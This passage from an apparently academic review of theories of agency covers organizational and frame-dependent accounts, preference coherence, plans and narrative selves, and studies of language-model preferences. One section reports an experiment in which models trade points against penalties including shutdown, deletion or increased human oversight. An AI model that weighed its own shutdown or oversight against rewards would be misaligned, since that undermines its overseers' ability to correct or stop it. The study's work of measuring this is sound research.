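| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium that swims towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction described, though the person with the tremor is an agent in other things she does.

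A system can be the source of an action without supplying most of the energy for it. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for the ability to change the conditions of an interaction. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings. Someone who dives off a cliff falls exactly like someone who slips, except that the diver starts the fall with her leg muscles. After that, gravity supplies nearly all the energy.

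Their full definition begins with a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others and helps keep at least one going. Any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. In a cell, chemical reactions build a membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that the reactions need. This gives the system a boundary that no observer has to draw. The system also has norms, because some conditions keep the network going and others destroy it. The system is an agent if it changes its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of these processes.

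A thermostat fails because its sensor doesn't keep its switch in existence, nothing happens to the thermostat if the room gets too cold, and the norm of 20 degrees is its owner's. The lookup table fails for similar reasons. Letting a table control a bacterium's movements wouldn't get around this, because Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that the regulation must come from the system as a whole, and that a component which follows a fixed norm regardless of the system's present state is an outside constraint on it. They need to explain why this doesn't also exclude a brain. The best explanation is probably that a brain changes with the body it regulates, for example when the body is tired or hungry.

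The account's main drawback is that it excludes many machines, however capable they are. A robot that plans, learns and bargains is not an agent if its survival plays no part in what it does and all its norms come from its designers. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, since habits or social practices might also sustain themselves in the required way. They can therefore say that a hunger striker, who endangers her body for a cause, acts to maintain a way of life with its own norms. But the more kinds of self-maintenance they allow, the harder it is to say what they exclude. A company, for example, may qualify more easily than the robot, because it pays its workers from its sales and makes its sales through its workers.

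Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces the same idea from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. The account is more convincing as an explanation of how things can matter to a system in a world that previously had no agents than as a reason to deny that the robot acts.

### Frames of reference

Whether a system counts as an agent may depend on how an observer describes it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend this claim. They divide agency into four properties, based mainly on those in *Defining Agency*, and argue that we can attribute each of them only relative to a prior choice. They call the four choices together a reference frame. Applied to a thermostat, the choices might look like this:

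| Property | A frame on which the thermostat has it | A frame on which it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The device is one system and the room is its surroundings. | The device is only a part of the heating system. |
| Source of action | The switch starts the heater. | The person who set the dial starts the heater. |
| Goal | It aims at 20 degrees. | A metal strip bends as it warms up, and nothing more. |
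| Adaptivity | Its output changes with the temperature. | It follows the same rule all the time. |

Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens. An observer could say that this is its goal, or even that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need some principle, such as preferring simpler or more useful explanations, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

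They rely on Kenton and colleagues for the source of action. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a model contains. If we leave the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the algorithm's output implies that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square for its own sake.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have no precise definition of a reference frame and no proof that agency depends on one, though they suspect both are within reach.

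One objection is that an observer who chooses a frame is already an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues make this point about boundaries. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, then the observer needs a second observer to be an individual, and so on. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the argument and also objects that interpretations of a system may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that observers create agents, but Abel and colleagues needn't think so. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a passing car, whether or not anyone measures them.

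The comparison with physics also shows that little may follow from frame-dependence. Once we specify the frame, the train's speed is a plain fact. It is also a plain fact that a thermostat's output changes with the temperature while its rule stays the same. People who disagree about whether the thermostat is "adaptive" may be using one word for two properties. If so, we need to ask a clearer question rather than specify a frame.

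Some frames also predict better than others. The model without the cheese predicts that the mouse will still head for the right-hand square when an experimenter moves the cheese to the left. The fuller model correctly predicts that the mouse will turn round. So the choice of variables isn't arbitrary for someone who wants to know what the mouse will do under new conditions. Abel and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing frames. Their argument still supports a weaker claim, that different purposes may call for different frames. An engineer who repairs thermostats and a biologist who studies the origin of life may reasonably count different systems as agents.

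### People who violate the conditions

The necessity thesis faces a simpler problem, because people are agents and they violate all sorts of conditions on preferences. The Allais choices respect stochastic dominance, so they count only against the stronger thesis that every agent maximizes expected utility. But people sometimes choose dominated gambles too. In 1986 Tversky and his colleague Daniel Kahneman published an experiment with these two gambles:

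| | Gamble C | Gamble D |
|---|---|---|
| Win $45 | 6% | 7% |
| Win $30 | 1% | – |
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Lose $10 | – | 1% |
| Lose $15 | 3% | 2% |

Gamble D stochastically dominates gamble C, but 58% of the participants chose C, perhaps because C has two ways of winning and only one of losing. When Tversky and Kahneman rewrote the gambles to make them easy to compare line by line, everyone chose the dominant one.

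The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different pattern in 1971, called preference reversal. Suppose one bet offers a 35/36 chance of $4 and another an 11/36 chance of $16. Many people pick the first when choosing between them, but ask a higher price to sell the second. Say a woman values the likely bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the likely bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3.50. She then holds neither bet, as at the start, and has lost $1.50.

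People also change their minds for no reason they can name and abandon plans they could easily have carried out. It is more plausible that agency doesn't require full coherence than that they aren't agents at those moments, as the necessity thesis implies, because the woman who sells her bet too cheaply is plainly acting on purpose. We then have to explain what the conditions have to do with agency at all.

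### Degrees, ideals and tests of an interpretation

If agency comes in degrees, the woman can be an agent without being a perfect one. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- representing its surroundings and the actions open to it
- having goals
- assigning expected values to actions
- choosing between actions
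- planning and monitoring itself
- learning from results
- doing all this without outside control

Some researchers give each system a profile across several dimensions of agency instead of a single score. A sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for a place to settle rates low on these dimensions, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists three dimensions: operating independently, persisting with a goal despite obstacles, and preference rigidity, which is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks.

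Coherence is only one of several dimensions of agency, since a thermostat is more coherent than any human being but less of an agent than most insects. Coherence probably matters more in systems with many different choices to make. Measures based on a policy alone also cannot distinguish a system from a lookup table that copies its policy. Under Xu and Rivera's ratio, for example, both would get the same score.

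A second answer is that the conditions are ideals, which agents ought to meet but often don't. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that an agent can fail to live up to its norms, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey the laws of nature. Savage came to see his own Allais choices as a failure of this kind. On this view, an agent is something the ideals apply to, whether or not it meets them. This explains why we don't take the thermostat's perfect record as evidence that it is an agent.

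But people disagree about which conditions are ideals. Some people hear the case for independence and keep their Allais choices anyway, and many philosophers see nothing wrong with preferential gaps. An ideal also doesn't specify how far someone can fall short of it and still be an agent. If someone's movements had no connection with anything she wanted or believed, we would doubt that she was acting at all, rather than call her a very bad agent. So agency requires some coherence, at least for as long as it takes to carry out an action. People who make the Allais choices or show a preference reversal are still far more coherent than this minimum.

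A third answer, which owes most to Davidson, is that the conditions are tests of an interpretation. If our account of what a person wants implies that she constantly contradicts herself, we have probably misunderstood her. Sen's dinner guest seems inconsistent about apples until we realise that he is trying to be polite. An interpretation may leave some mistakes unexplained, as long as it makes sense of most of what the person does.

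Apparent incoherence may also result from a limitation. In a well-known puzzle that McGregor and colleagues discuss, an absent-minded driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. In the usual version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. If he always leaves at the first exit he sees, he gets 0, and if he never leaves, he gets 1. But suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit. His expected payoff is

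4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Someone who watched him leave on some nights and drive on past the same exit on others might think that his preferences were unstable. In fact he has one fixed ranking and a poor memory, and he is doing as well as he can.

The danger of this approach is that a charitable interpreter can excuse any mistake by inventing a limitation or an unusual taste that makes the choice reasonable. We therefore need independent evidence, such as a memory test for the driver. Tversky and Kahneman's second experiment provides such evidence. If people chose gamble C because they like having two ways of winning, they should still choose it when they can compare the gambles line by line. If they wanted more money and misread the gambles, they should switch to D. Everyone chose the better gamble once the comparison was easy, so it is much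 more likely that the participants who chose C wanted more money and failed to act on that preference because they misread the gambles.

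## What planning and a narrative self-model are said to add

People misjudge gambles and contradict their own preferences, yet they still catch trains and earn degrees. It is not obvious that a ranking of outcomes could keep them going from one step to the next. Philosophers have proposed additions ranging from a plan, the most modest, to a narrative self-model, the most demanding. A system with a narrative self-model represents itself as one continuing character with a past and a future, and uses that representation in deciding what to do.

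### Plans that settle questions

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, so people who will be busy later have to do some of it in advance. They also need to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own later activities.

In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This settles whether he is going, but he must now decide how to get to the airport. His other plans rule out some options. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he is meeting an old friend then, so he compares only a cab and a bus. A complete ranking of possible weekends would contain the same answer, but he would have to compare whole weekends to find it, whereas his plans let him solve one small problem at a time.

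This works only if he doesn't keep reopening his plans. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than she expected. Say that the time and trouble of rethinking her evening would be as bad for her as losing €5, and that one time in ten it would lead her to something €20 better. On average she would gain €2 and lose €5, so she does better with a habit of simply going in. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an intention even if it would have been reasonable to drop it after reconsidering. Unlike a resolute chooser, who sticks to a plan while knowing that she would now choose something else, the theatregoer never finds out whether she would.

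*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) criticises Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from differences between expected and actual results. It disputes his claims that forming an intention precedes planning and ends deliberation, and that people then switch from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. The criticism has some force, since a learner could keep revising its estimate of a goal's value while working out how to reach it. But such a learner would still save effort by ruling out some options in advance. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) gave plans this role in a design for an artificial agent with limited resources. The agent's plans reduce the reasoning it still has to do, and they can do this without the agent having a story about itself.

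Plans also connect what a person does at different times. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. He cannot compare the two. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, each decision expresses something he values, and neither goes against his ranking. Bratman thinks that the man governs himself at each moment, but that he would govern himself more fully over time if he kept to his first decision.

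Bratman explains this by comparing one person's activity over time to cooperation between people. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly through the other's efforts, and each adjusts the details to fit. Someone who decides in the morning how to answer an interviewer's questions that evening expects to act through an intention she will still have then, and in the evening she fills in the details to fit what she decided. The cooperation is one-sided because what she does in the evening cannot affect what she decided in the morning, so Bratman rejects the idea that earlier and later selves strike a bargain. He also distinguishes self-governance from self-management. Ulysses manages himself when he has himself tied to the mast to get past the sirens, but he isn't governing himself while they sing.

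### Making oneself into one agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard goes further and holds that acting at all involves making oneself into a single agent, which she calls self-constitution. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the patient's leg jerks, something in the patient causes the movement, but he doesn't do it. For a movement to be his action, it has to come from him as a whole. If he always followed his strongest impulse, nothing would distinguish him from his impulses. Korsgaard argues that he needs a principle for choosing among them, and a principle applies to more than one occasion.

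Someone who sets out to write a book will have to contend with laziness, fear and more attractive invitations. If she is ready to drop the book whenever one of these is stronger, Korsgaard would say that she never willed to write it, and only had a wish that was strongest for a while. To will the book, she has to commit herself to the later steps, and so treat the person who will be tempted tomorrow as the same agent. A preference ranking with "finished book" at the top doesn't include that commitment.

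Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, notes that self-constitution sounds paradoxical, like a rabbit pulling itself out of a hat. Korsgaard answers that an agent keeps itself unified by acting, much as a living thing keeps itself alive. Her answer resembles the organizational accounts of agency.

Korsgaard's argument is more convincing about self-governance than about agency in general. A woman who gives up her book at the first invitation may already have written three pages, and she wrote them on purpose. Korsgaard can call this defective action, and she counts animals as agents whose instincts supply their principles. But then an agent may need a principle only for as long as its action lasts, here an hour or two. A defender of time-slice rationality would also deny that the woman's earlier decision binds her now. Even if Korsgaard is right, a commitment to finish something need not take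 the form of a story.

### Four accounts of the self as a story

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, regards the self as a useful fiction. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett thinks we similarly make sense of a human being's behaviour by supposing there is one self behind it. Looking for that self in the brain would be a mistake about what kind of thing it is.

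Dennett imagines a machine that writes novels, including the life story of a character called Gilbert. He then gives it wheels and a camera, and Gilbert's adventures begin to match the machine's own. If someone hits the machine, someone soon hits Gilbert in the story. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious and does not know that it is creating a character, and he thinks the same is true of a brain. Like other fictional characters, a self can be indeterminate. There is no fact about whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, and some questions about a person may have no answer until she gives one.

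The story still has to fit the person's life to some extent. Hiller's *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves* gives the example of a professor in Oregon whose story about herself concerns a prince in medieval Spain. Such a story would not create a self on any plausible version of Dennett's view.

Velleman accepts most of Dennett's view but denies that the self is unreal. He thinks people invent the characters they play and also really are those characters, because their stories guide what they do. His account requires the story to be a cause of behaviour, whereas in Dennett's version an observer could use the story to interpret behaviour even if it influenced nothing.

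In *Against Narrativity*, Strawson reports Marya Schechtman's view that someone creates her identity as a person by forming a story of her life. The story must be broadly accurate, and she must be able to tell at least part of it. A creature without such a story could still have experiences and act, but it would not be a person in this sense.

Alasdair MacIntyre and Paul Ricoeur make stronger claims about whole lives. MacIntyre holds that the unity of a life is the unity of a quest for the good. Ricoeur asks how anyone could give an ethical character to her life as a whole without gathering it into a narrative. Neither claim implies that someone needs a life story to perform a simple action. But MacIntyre also holds that we can understand actions only as parts of stories, and the philosopher Charles Taylor calls seeing one's life as a story an "inescapable structural requirement of human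 agency".

### How a self-description can make itself true

Velleman borrows Dennett's robot, Gilbert, to show how a story could guide action. Gilbert is rolling down a corridor while two of his programs compete to steer him. One would send him to the supply closet for new batteries, and the other would send him to fetch a library book for a professor. A third program composes a story meant to match his life. It can make the two match by reporting what he has done or by getting him to do what it has reported.

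For example, suppose the battery program pushes with a strength of 5 and the library program with a strength of 4. The drive to keep the story true adds 2 to whichever destination Gilbert announces.

1. *Self-description.* The story program notes that the batteries will last a while and that the professor is waiting. A trip to the library makes the best continuation, so it announces that Gilbert is on his way there.
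2. *Expectation.* Gilbert now represents himself as heading for the library. The drive to keep the story true raises the library's strength to 6, against 5 for the closet.
3. *Action.* He goes to the library.
4. *Revised story.* The program records that he went there partly because he had said he would. He has the book and his batteries are lower, so a trip to the closet now makes a good next episode.

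If Gilbert had announced the closet instead, it would have won by 7 to 4. Either announcement would have come true, so the facts beforehand did not settle which one he should make. In general, if the two programs push with strengths a and b, and the drive adds m to whichever one he announces, both announcements are self-fulfilling when |a − b| < m. The story can change which motive wins, but only by adding to motives he already has. If the batteries were nearly flat and their program pushed with a strength of 9, Gilbert would announce the library and still end up at the closet. Velleman counts such failures as weakness of will.

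People seem to do something similar. Someone pottering about the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home", and saying it gets her to leave. Velleman also cites a 1987 study in which people greatly overestimated how likely they were to vote, but those who predicted they would vote did so more often than average. The study is weaker evidence than everyday cases like the one above, because a larger replication in 2003 found no effect.

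Velleman claims that Gilbert literally decides, and does so for reasons, because the story program picks the continuation that makes most sense. This would be circular if a continuation made sense only because Gilbert had reasons for it, so Velleman bases making sense on causal explanation instead. Gilbert knows which of his programs are running and can therefore tell which action they would best explain, just as people look to their desires and beliefs to tell which action those would best explain.

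But an action can make sense without being good for the person. Velleman discusses a case from 1945 in which the psychologist Prescott Lecky described an intelligent student who kept misspelling words because he had come to think of himself as a poor speller. Velleman suspects that Lecky exaggerated but would like to believe he was partly right. If he was, a drive towards a coherent story can work against a person's preferences, since misspelling kept the student's story about himself coherent even though he might have much preferred to spell well.

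### The argument that every agent needs a narrative

MacIntyre's and Charles Taylor's remarks suggest an argument that narrative is necessary for agency itself:

1. An agent acts intentionally.
2. What someone is intentionally doing depends on what led up to it and on what she means to bring about.
3. To act intentionally, she must have some grasp of what she is doing.
4. So she must represent her action as part of a sequence with a past and an intended future.
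5. A representation of such a sequence, with herself as the main character, is a narrative.
6. So every agent has a narrative about itself.

Leuenberger's *A Narrative Pattern-Theory of the Self* adapts an example from MacIntyre that supports the second premise. Someone reading an article may be doing research, filling the time before dinner or counting the spelling errors. To tell which, we have to know her aims and something about her circumstances. But how much we have to know depends on the action. To understand why someone pulls her hand away from a wasp, we only need to know about the last second or two.

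The third premise excludes a bacterium that swims towards food, though some accounts treat it as an agent. The premise may also exclude infants. Menary argues that we shouldn't expect to find narratives in our more basic bodily dealings with the world, and notes that very young children have only a rudimentary sense of themselves as actors. Yet a one-year-old who crawls across a room to get a ball is acting on purpose.

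The fifth premise is the most problematic because "narrative" can be defined weakly or strongly. Making coffee involves thinking ahead and doing things in the right order. If that is enough for a narrative, then most agents have narratives, but Strawson considers this claim trivial, and Bratman's account of plans already covers it. If a narrative must also have a theme, or make sense of a large part of someone's life, then people can make coffee without one and the premise is false.

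Velleman avoids the stronger claim. He thinks people tell many small, disconnected stories about things as minor as answering the phone or scratching an itch, and that most of these stories never become part of a life story. This makes his account more plausible, but it also brings it close to Bratman's. Velleman's stories, like Bratman's plans, include what a person will do. The main difference is that the stories also include an explanation of why she would do it, and this explanation influences her choice.

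### Whether a plan or a record would do instead

Even if narrative is not necessary for agency, it may do something that a plan or a memory cannot, such as help an agent choose between options when a preferential gap leaves the choice open. The traveller who has no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona could toss a coin, write the result in her diary and follow it. She could choose less arbitrarily by considering which city better fits the story of her life. If she spent the winter learning Portuguese, that would be Lisbon. But if she cares about using her Portuguese, she is already weighing that, and if she doesn't, the story seems no better than the coin. Velleman could reply that people always care to some extent about being able to make sense of what they do. Intelligibility would then be another consideration alongside price and architecture, and it might or might not close the gap.

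Stories may still make the choice easier. According to *Stories and Selves* (2024), they help people understand past events and provide templates for action. Someone who thinks of herself as the kind of person who takes night trains can plan a holiday quickly, but a list of her travel habits would serve much the same purpose.

A narrative self-model might also determine which past choices count as commitments. Thornley's rule about options an agent has turned down applies to every refusal alike, but people treat a promise to cook for a friend very differently from a decision to skip the soup. Unlike a list of past choices, a plan shows this difference, because a person who forms an intention marks a question as settled.

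Plans give less clear guidance about old commitments that no longer seem one's own. Leuenberger imagines a woman who tells a friend that her aggressive outbursts weren't really her, because a tumour caused them, and argues that people define themselves partly through such accounts. A medical record could show that the tumour caused the outbursts, but the woman still has to decide whether to disown what she said during them. She could disown it by adopting a general policy of disregarding decisions she made while ill. Bratman counts such policies as plans, so she doesn't need her story to follow the policy, though telling it may help her arrive at one.

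Some outcomes concern the system itself, such as being comfortable in old age. A system that cares about them needs to know whose old age it is. In ordinary life a name or a body is enough to identify the person, and Velleman does not rely on a narrative to do so. He considers himself the same person who cut his finger with a pocketknife in the summer of 1959, although no single narrative connects that event with the letter he is typing. He explains the connection between a person's past and future by the way she remembers and anticipates things from the inside.

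A person's story about themselves doesn't settle the hard cases of personal identity either. If each half of a woman's brain is transplanted into a different body, both of the people who wake up can continue her story. At most, the story may affect how much she cares about each of them beforehand. Someone who only wants a wall to be blue doesn't need to settle whose future it is.

The best case for something like a narrative is the need to distinguish a change of mind from a malfunction. Suppose the traveller chose Lisbon yesterday and chooses Barcelona today. We can't tell from the two choices alone whether she learned something, had a gap and picked at random, or had a head injury. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, draws a similar distinction between revising a commitment because it proved mistaken and merely shifting state in response to new inputs.

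To tell which has happened, the traveller needs to know why she chose Lisbon and what has changed since. If she chose it for the price and the fare has doubled, she has changed her mind for a reason. If she remembers firmly preferring Lisbon and can find no reason for the change, she should at least consider that something has gone wrong. The record she needs connects events by causes and reasons, so it is more like a story than a list or a simple plan, though it may cover only two days and one ticket.

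### Stories that people make up afterwards

An inaccurate story would make malfunctions harder to detect. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain. The neuroscientists showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. His left hand, which the right half controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. The half that controlled his speech had not seen the snow, and when they asked him why he had chosen the shovel, he answered that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

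Dennett draws on Gazzaniga's research to argue that healthy people also tell a single good story about behaviour that is not fully unified. If he is right, a person could sincerely explain a malfunction as a change of mind. Notes made at the time of the original choice would then be more reliable than her later account of it.

Strawson also worries about memory. He cites research suggesting that each conscious recall of an event alters the memory, and infers that people who often retell their lives drift away from the truth. He discusses John Dean, who testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. Recordings later showed that Dean had been right about people's basic positions but wrong about exactly what they had said. Strawson sees no reason to think that pride or guilt caused the mistakes. People may revise the past simply to make a coherent story out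 of what little they remember.

This is a reason not to trust every story, but it doesn't count against all narrative accounts. Strawson himself accepts that people can tell stories without falsifying anything. IAI's *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves* argues that stories can help constitute someone's identity without automatically being true, which leaves room for self-deception. Velleman's loop is also less vulnerable than a memoir, because Gilbert announces where he is going before he gets there. If he says he is going to the library and arrives at the closet, anyone can see the mistake, though his explanation of why he went is harder to check.

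### People who do not live their lives as stories

Strawson's main objection is that some people do not experience their lives as narratives. He calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of the self as something that existed in the more distant past and will exist in the more distant future. Episodic people do not think of the self this way, although they know that the same human being existed in that past.

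Strawson describes himself as Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self he now experiences. He cares about how he is now and has no interest in what he has made of his life. He thinks the past can shape someone without her recalling it, as practice shapes a musician's playing.

Being Diachronic is not enough to make someone live her life as a story. Strawson distinguishes three further tendencies: looking for a large-scale pattern in one's life, telling it as a story, and unconsciously altering the facts. He classifies several views of the narrative outlook accordingly, and then himself:

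| | Diachronic | Looks for a pattern | Tells a story | Alters the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sartre | Not his main concern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schechtman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Strawson himself | No | No | No | No, as far as he can tell |

If Strawson describes himself correctly, agents do not need a life story, since he can plan and finish an essay. They may still need plans, or short stories of the kind Velleman describes.

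Mark Robert Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, replies that philosophers have given too much weight to Strawson's report about himself. Strawson offers no empirical studies of Episodic people, and his other examples are mostly famous writers whose work he interprets. Taylor also cites clinical evidence that people who have just been through combat trauma may be unable to put the events in order and may feel disconnected from reality. Psychiatrists have described borderline personality disorder as a fragmentation of the narrative self, in which wishes arise and vanish without forming a lasting will.

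This evidence justifies asking Strawson for more support. But it comes from people with many other difficulties, so it cannot show that the lack of a narrative causes their trouble. These patients also act on purpose, even when they struggle to direct their lives, so the evidence is more relevant to self-governance than to whether someone is an agent.

Taylor's other objection is that Episodic people cannot have integrity. They feel that someone else chose their ideals, so they could not tell a change of mind from a betrayal of themselves. Strawson's view of promises suggests an answer. In his example, which Taylor discusses, Lucy has told Louis that she will do something, and Louis is relying on her. Other things being equal, she ought to do it, even if she feels that a different self made the promise. She can recognise the obligation because she knows that the same human being made the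 promise. She could recognise a broken ideal in the same way, though Taylor would say that she could not experience it as a betrayal of herself.

Stokes argues more narrowly, in *What's Missing in Episodic Self-Experience*, that Strawson has not established his claim that nothing of moral importance depends on being Diachronic, because he does not explain what Diachronic experience is like. Schechtman has changed her theory to make it compatible with Strawson's report.

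### Being an agent and being a person

Much of this dispute concerns persons, who have capacities that an agent doesn't need. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman describes adult humans as purposive agents who also reflect on their motives, make plans and see themselves as lasting over time. A creature could have purposes without these capacities. Rousse gives the example of a cat that has learned to expect food when it hears a tin opener. The cat cannot ask whether the sound is good evidence of food, and nobody holds it accountable for a mistaken inference. But on most accounts of agency, the cat is acting when it runs to the kitchen.

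Rousse thinks that holding someone accountable for her beliefs requires much more. She must be able to keep commitments over time, notice when they conflict, correct mistaken ones and explain herself to others. Leuenberger holds that some selves do not narrate at all, but that those who do can actively lead a life, and that some can enter into binding commitments and contracts.

Contracts may not require a narrative. Lucy can keep her promise by recognising that she made it, and a company can honour a twenty-year lease by consulting its files after everyone who signed it has left. Both need a record of the commitment and a readiness to treat it as their own. A life story may help people do this, and it may also help them judge whether they are living well, which is what interests MacIntyre and Ricoeur.

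Leuenberger gives a moral reason not to make narrative a condition of being a self or a person. Calling someone either one implies a special moral status, so a narrow definition could imply that toddlers and people with mental disabilities matter less. She prefers to treat the self as a cluster of bodily, emotional, social and other features, none of which is essential on its own. Someone who loses the ability to tell their own story would then still be a self, though a different kind.

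## Language models as a test case

Philosophers argue about agency mostly using the examples of people, who are plainly agents, and lookup tables, which hardly anyone would call agents. Language models lie somewhere in between. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some people regard the result as an agent, while others think it writes "I would rather save the giraffe" only because people write such sentences.

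Language models also avoid a problem with experiments on people. Someone who chose soup on Monday remembers it on Tuesday, and her tastes may have changed overnight. An experimenter can ask a model the same question fifty times, each time in a new conversation, so that no earlier answer affects a later one. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. If its answers conflict, the cause must be chance, since models usually pick tokens partly at random, or something in the wording. Researchers can also read some models' internal scores for each possible answer, or retrain a model and see what changes.

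### Fitting utilities to choices

Several recent studies build on *Utility Engineering* (2025) by Mazeika and colleagues, who described two outcomes to a model and asked which it preferred. The outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. Researchers collect thousands of such answers and look for a set of utilities that predicts them.

The usual method, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, allows for some randomness. It treats the value of each outcome as varying around an average. If outcomes i and j have average utilities μᵢ and μⱼ and variances σᵢ² and σⱼ², then the probability that the model picks i is

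P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the averages are equal, the probability is 1/2. If they differ by as much as the square root in the formula, it is 0.84. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until they fit the answers as well as possible.

Researchers then test the utilities on pairs they had set aside. The utilities predict cyclic preferences poorly, because any set of utilities gets at least one choice in each cycle wrong. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

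A good fit does not show that a model's preferences are complete. If a model picks each of two options half the time, both options get the same utility, whether the model is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. Only a small improvement to one option could reveal which is the case.

### Positions, deadlines and penalties

The order in which options appear affects many models' choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) had 30 models choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. They varied the order of the options and the labels. When a prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time.

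Qwen3-4B, the small model studied most closely, chose the payment that would come too late about half the time. Its choice depended on the position of the options rather than on chance. Swapping the options tended to change its answer, whereas changing the labels or the size of the reward made almost no difference. Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when the options changed places. So a model's preferences can be stable across contexts for one kind of question and not for a closely related one. Of the 30 models, only some from leading companies, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the payment that would arrive in time in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed when the deadlines were longer.

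Rios-Sialer and colleagues also estimated k, the measure of impatience in hyperbolic discounting, at below 0.005 for models and about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today for a model but only about $72 for a person. Asking for reasoning before the answer made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient, so k seems to depend on how the question is asked.

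Other researchers have looked for coherence in the trade-offs models make. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They told the models to score as many points as possible, but warned that choosing 3 would bring a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The penalty's severity ranged from 0 to 10, and each model faced every level fifty times. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

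A model that weighs points against shutdown should choose 3 when the penalty is mild and stop choosing it once the penalty is severe enough. Eight models and six kinds of consequence gave 48 combinations. Severity had a statistically significant effect on the choices in 23 of them, but only five of the 48 (10.4%) showed what the researchers counted as coherent trade-offs. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3%.) In 26 combinations they found no trade-off.

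The researchers conclude that current systems lack unified preferences. This is too strong for some of the 26 combinations. A model that always chooses 3 shows no concern about shutdown, but it has a coherent ranking in which only points count, which it was prompted to maximize. The better evidence of incoherence is that in 45.8% of the combinations the choices shifted erratically as the severity increased.

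### Dominance in a single token

Studies of risk have found more orderly choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by producing a single token, "A" or "B". Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return may vary.

Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If the scores for A and B are u(A) and u(B), then

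P(A) / P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster point out that economists use the same formula to describe people's choices, with utilities in place of logits. Economists have to infer a person's utilities, but anyone with access to a model's weights can read its scores directly.

All twelve models favoured an investment that had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation than the alternative. A model that chose A over B and B over C nearly always chose A over C. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score for this consistency, 0.857, and several models scored 1.

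The paper describes the first of these results as respect for stochastic dominance, but it is a different condition. Suppose a model can choose between $10 for certain and a one in ten chance of $50. The certain $10 has a higher average and no spread, but only the gamble offers a chance of $50, so neither option stochastically dominates the other. A model that took the gamble would fail Buchanan and Foster's test without violating stochastic dominance.

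The scores are also corrected for the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes any fixed advantage that a position has. They measured that advantage separately by offering two identical investments. A model that ignores position should give each label the same probability, but ten of the twelve models put at least 80% of the probability on one label. Without the correction, this bias can decide the choice when two options are nearly equal in value.

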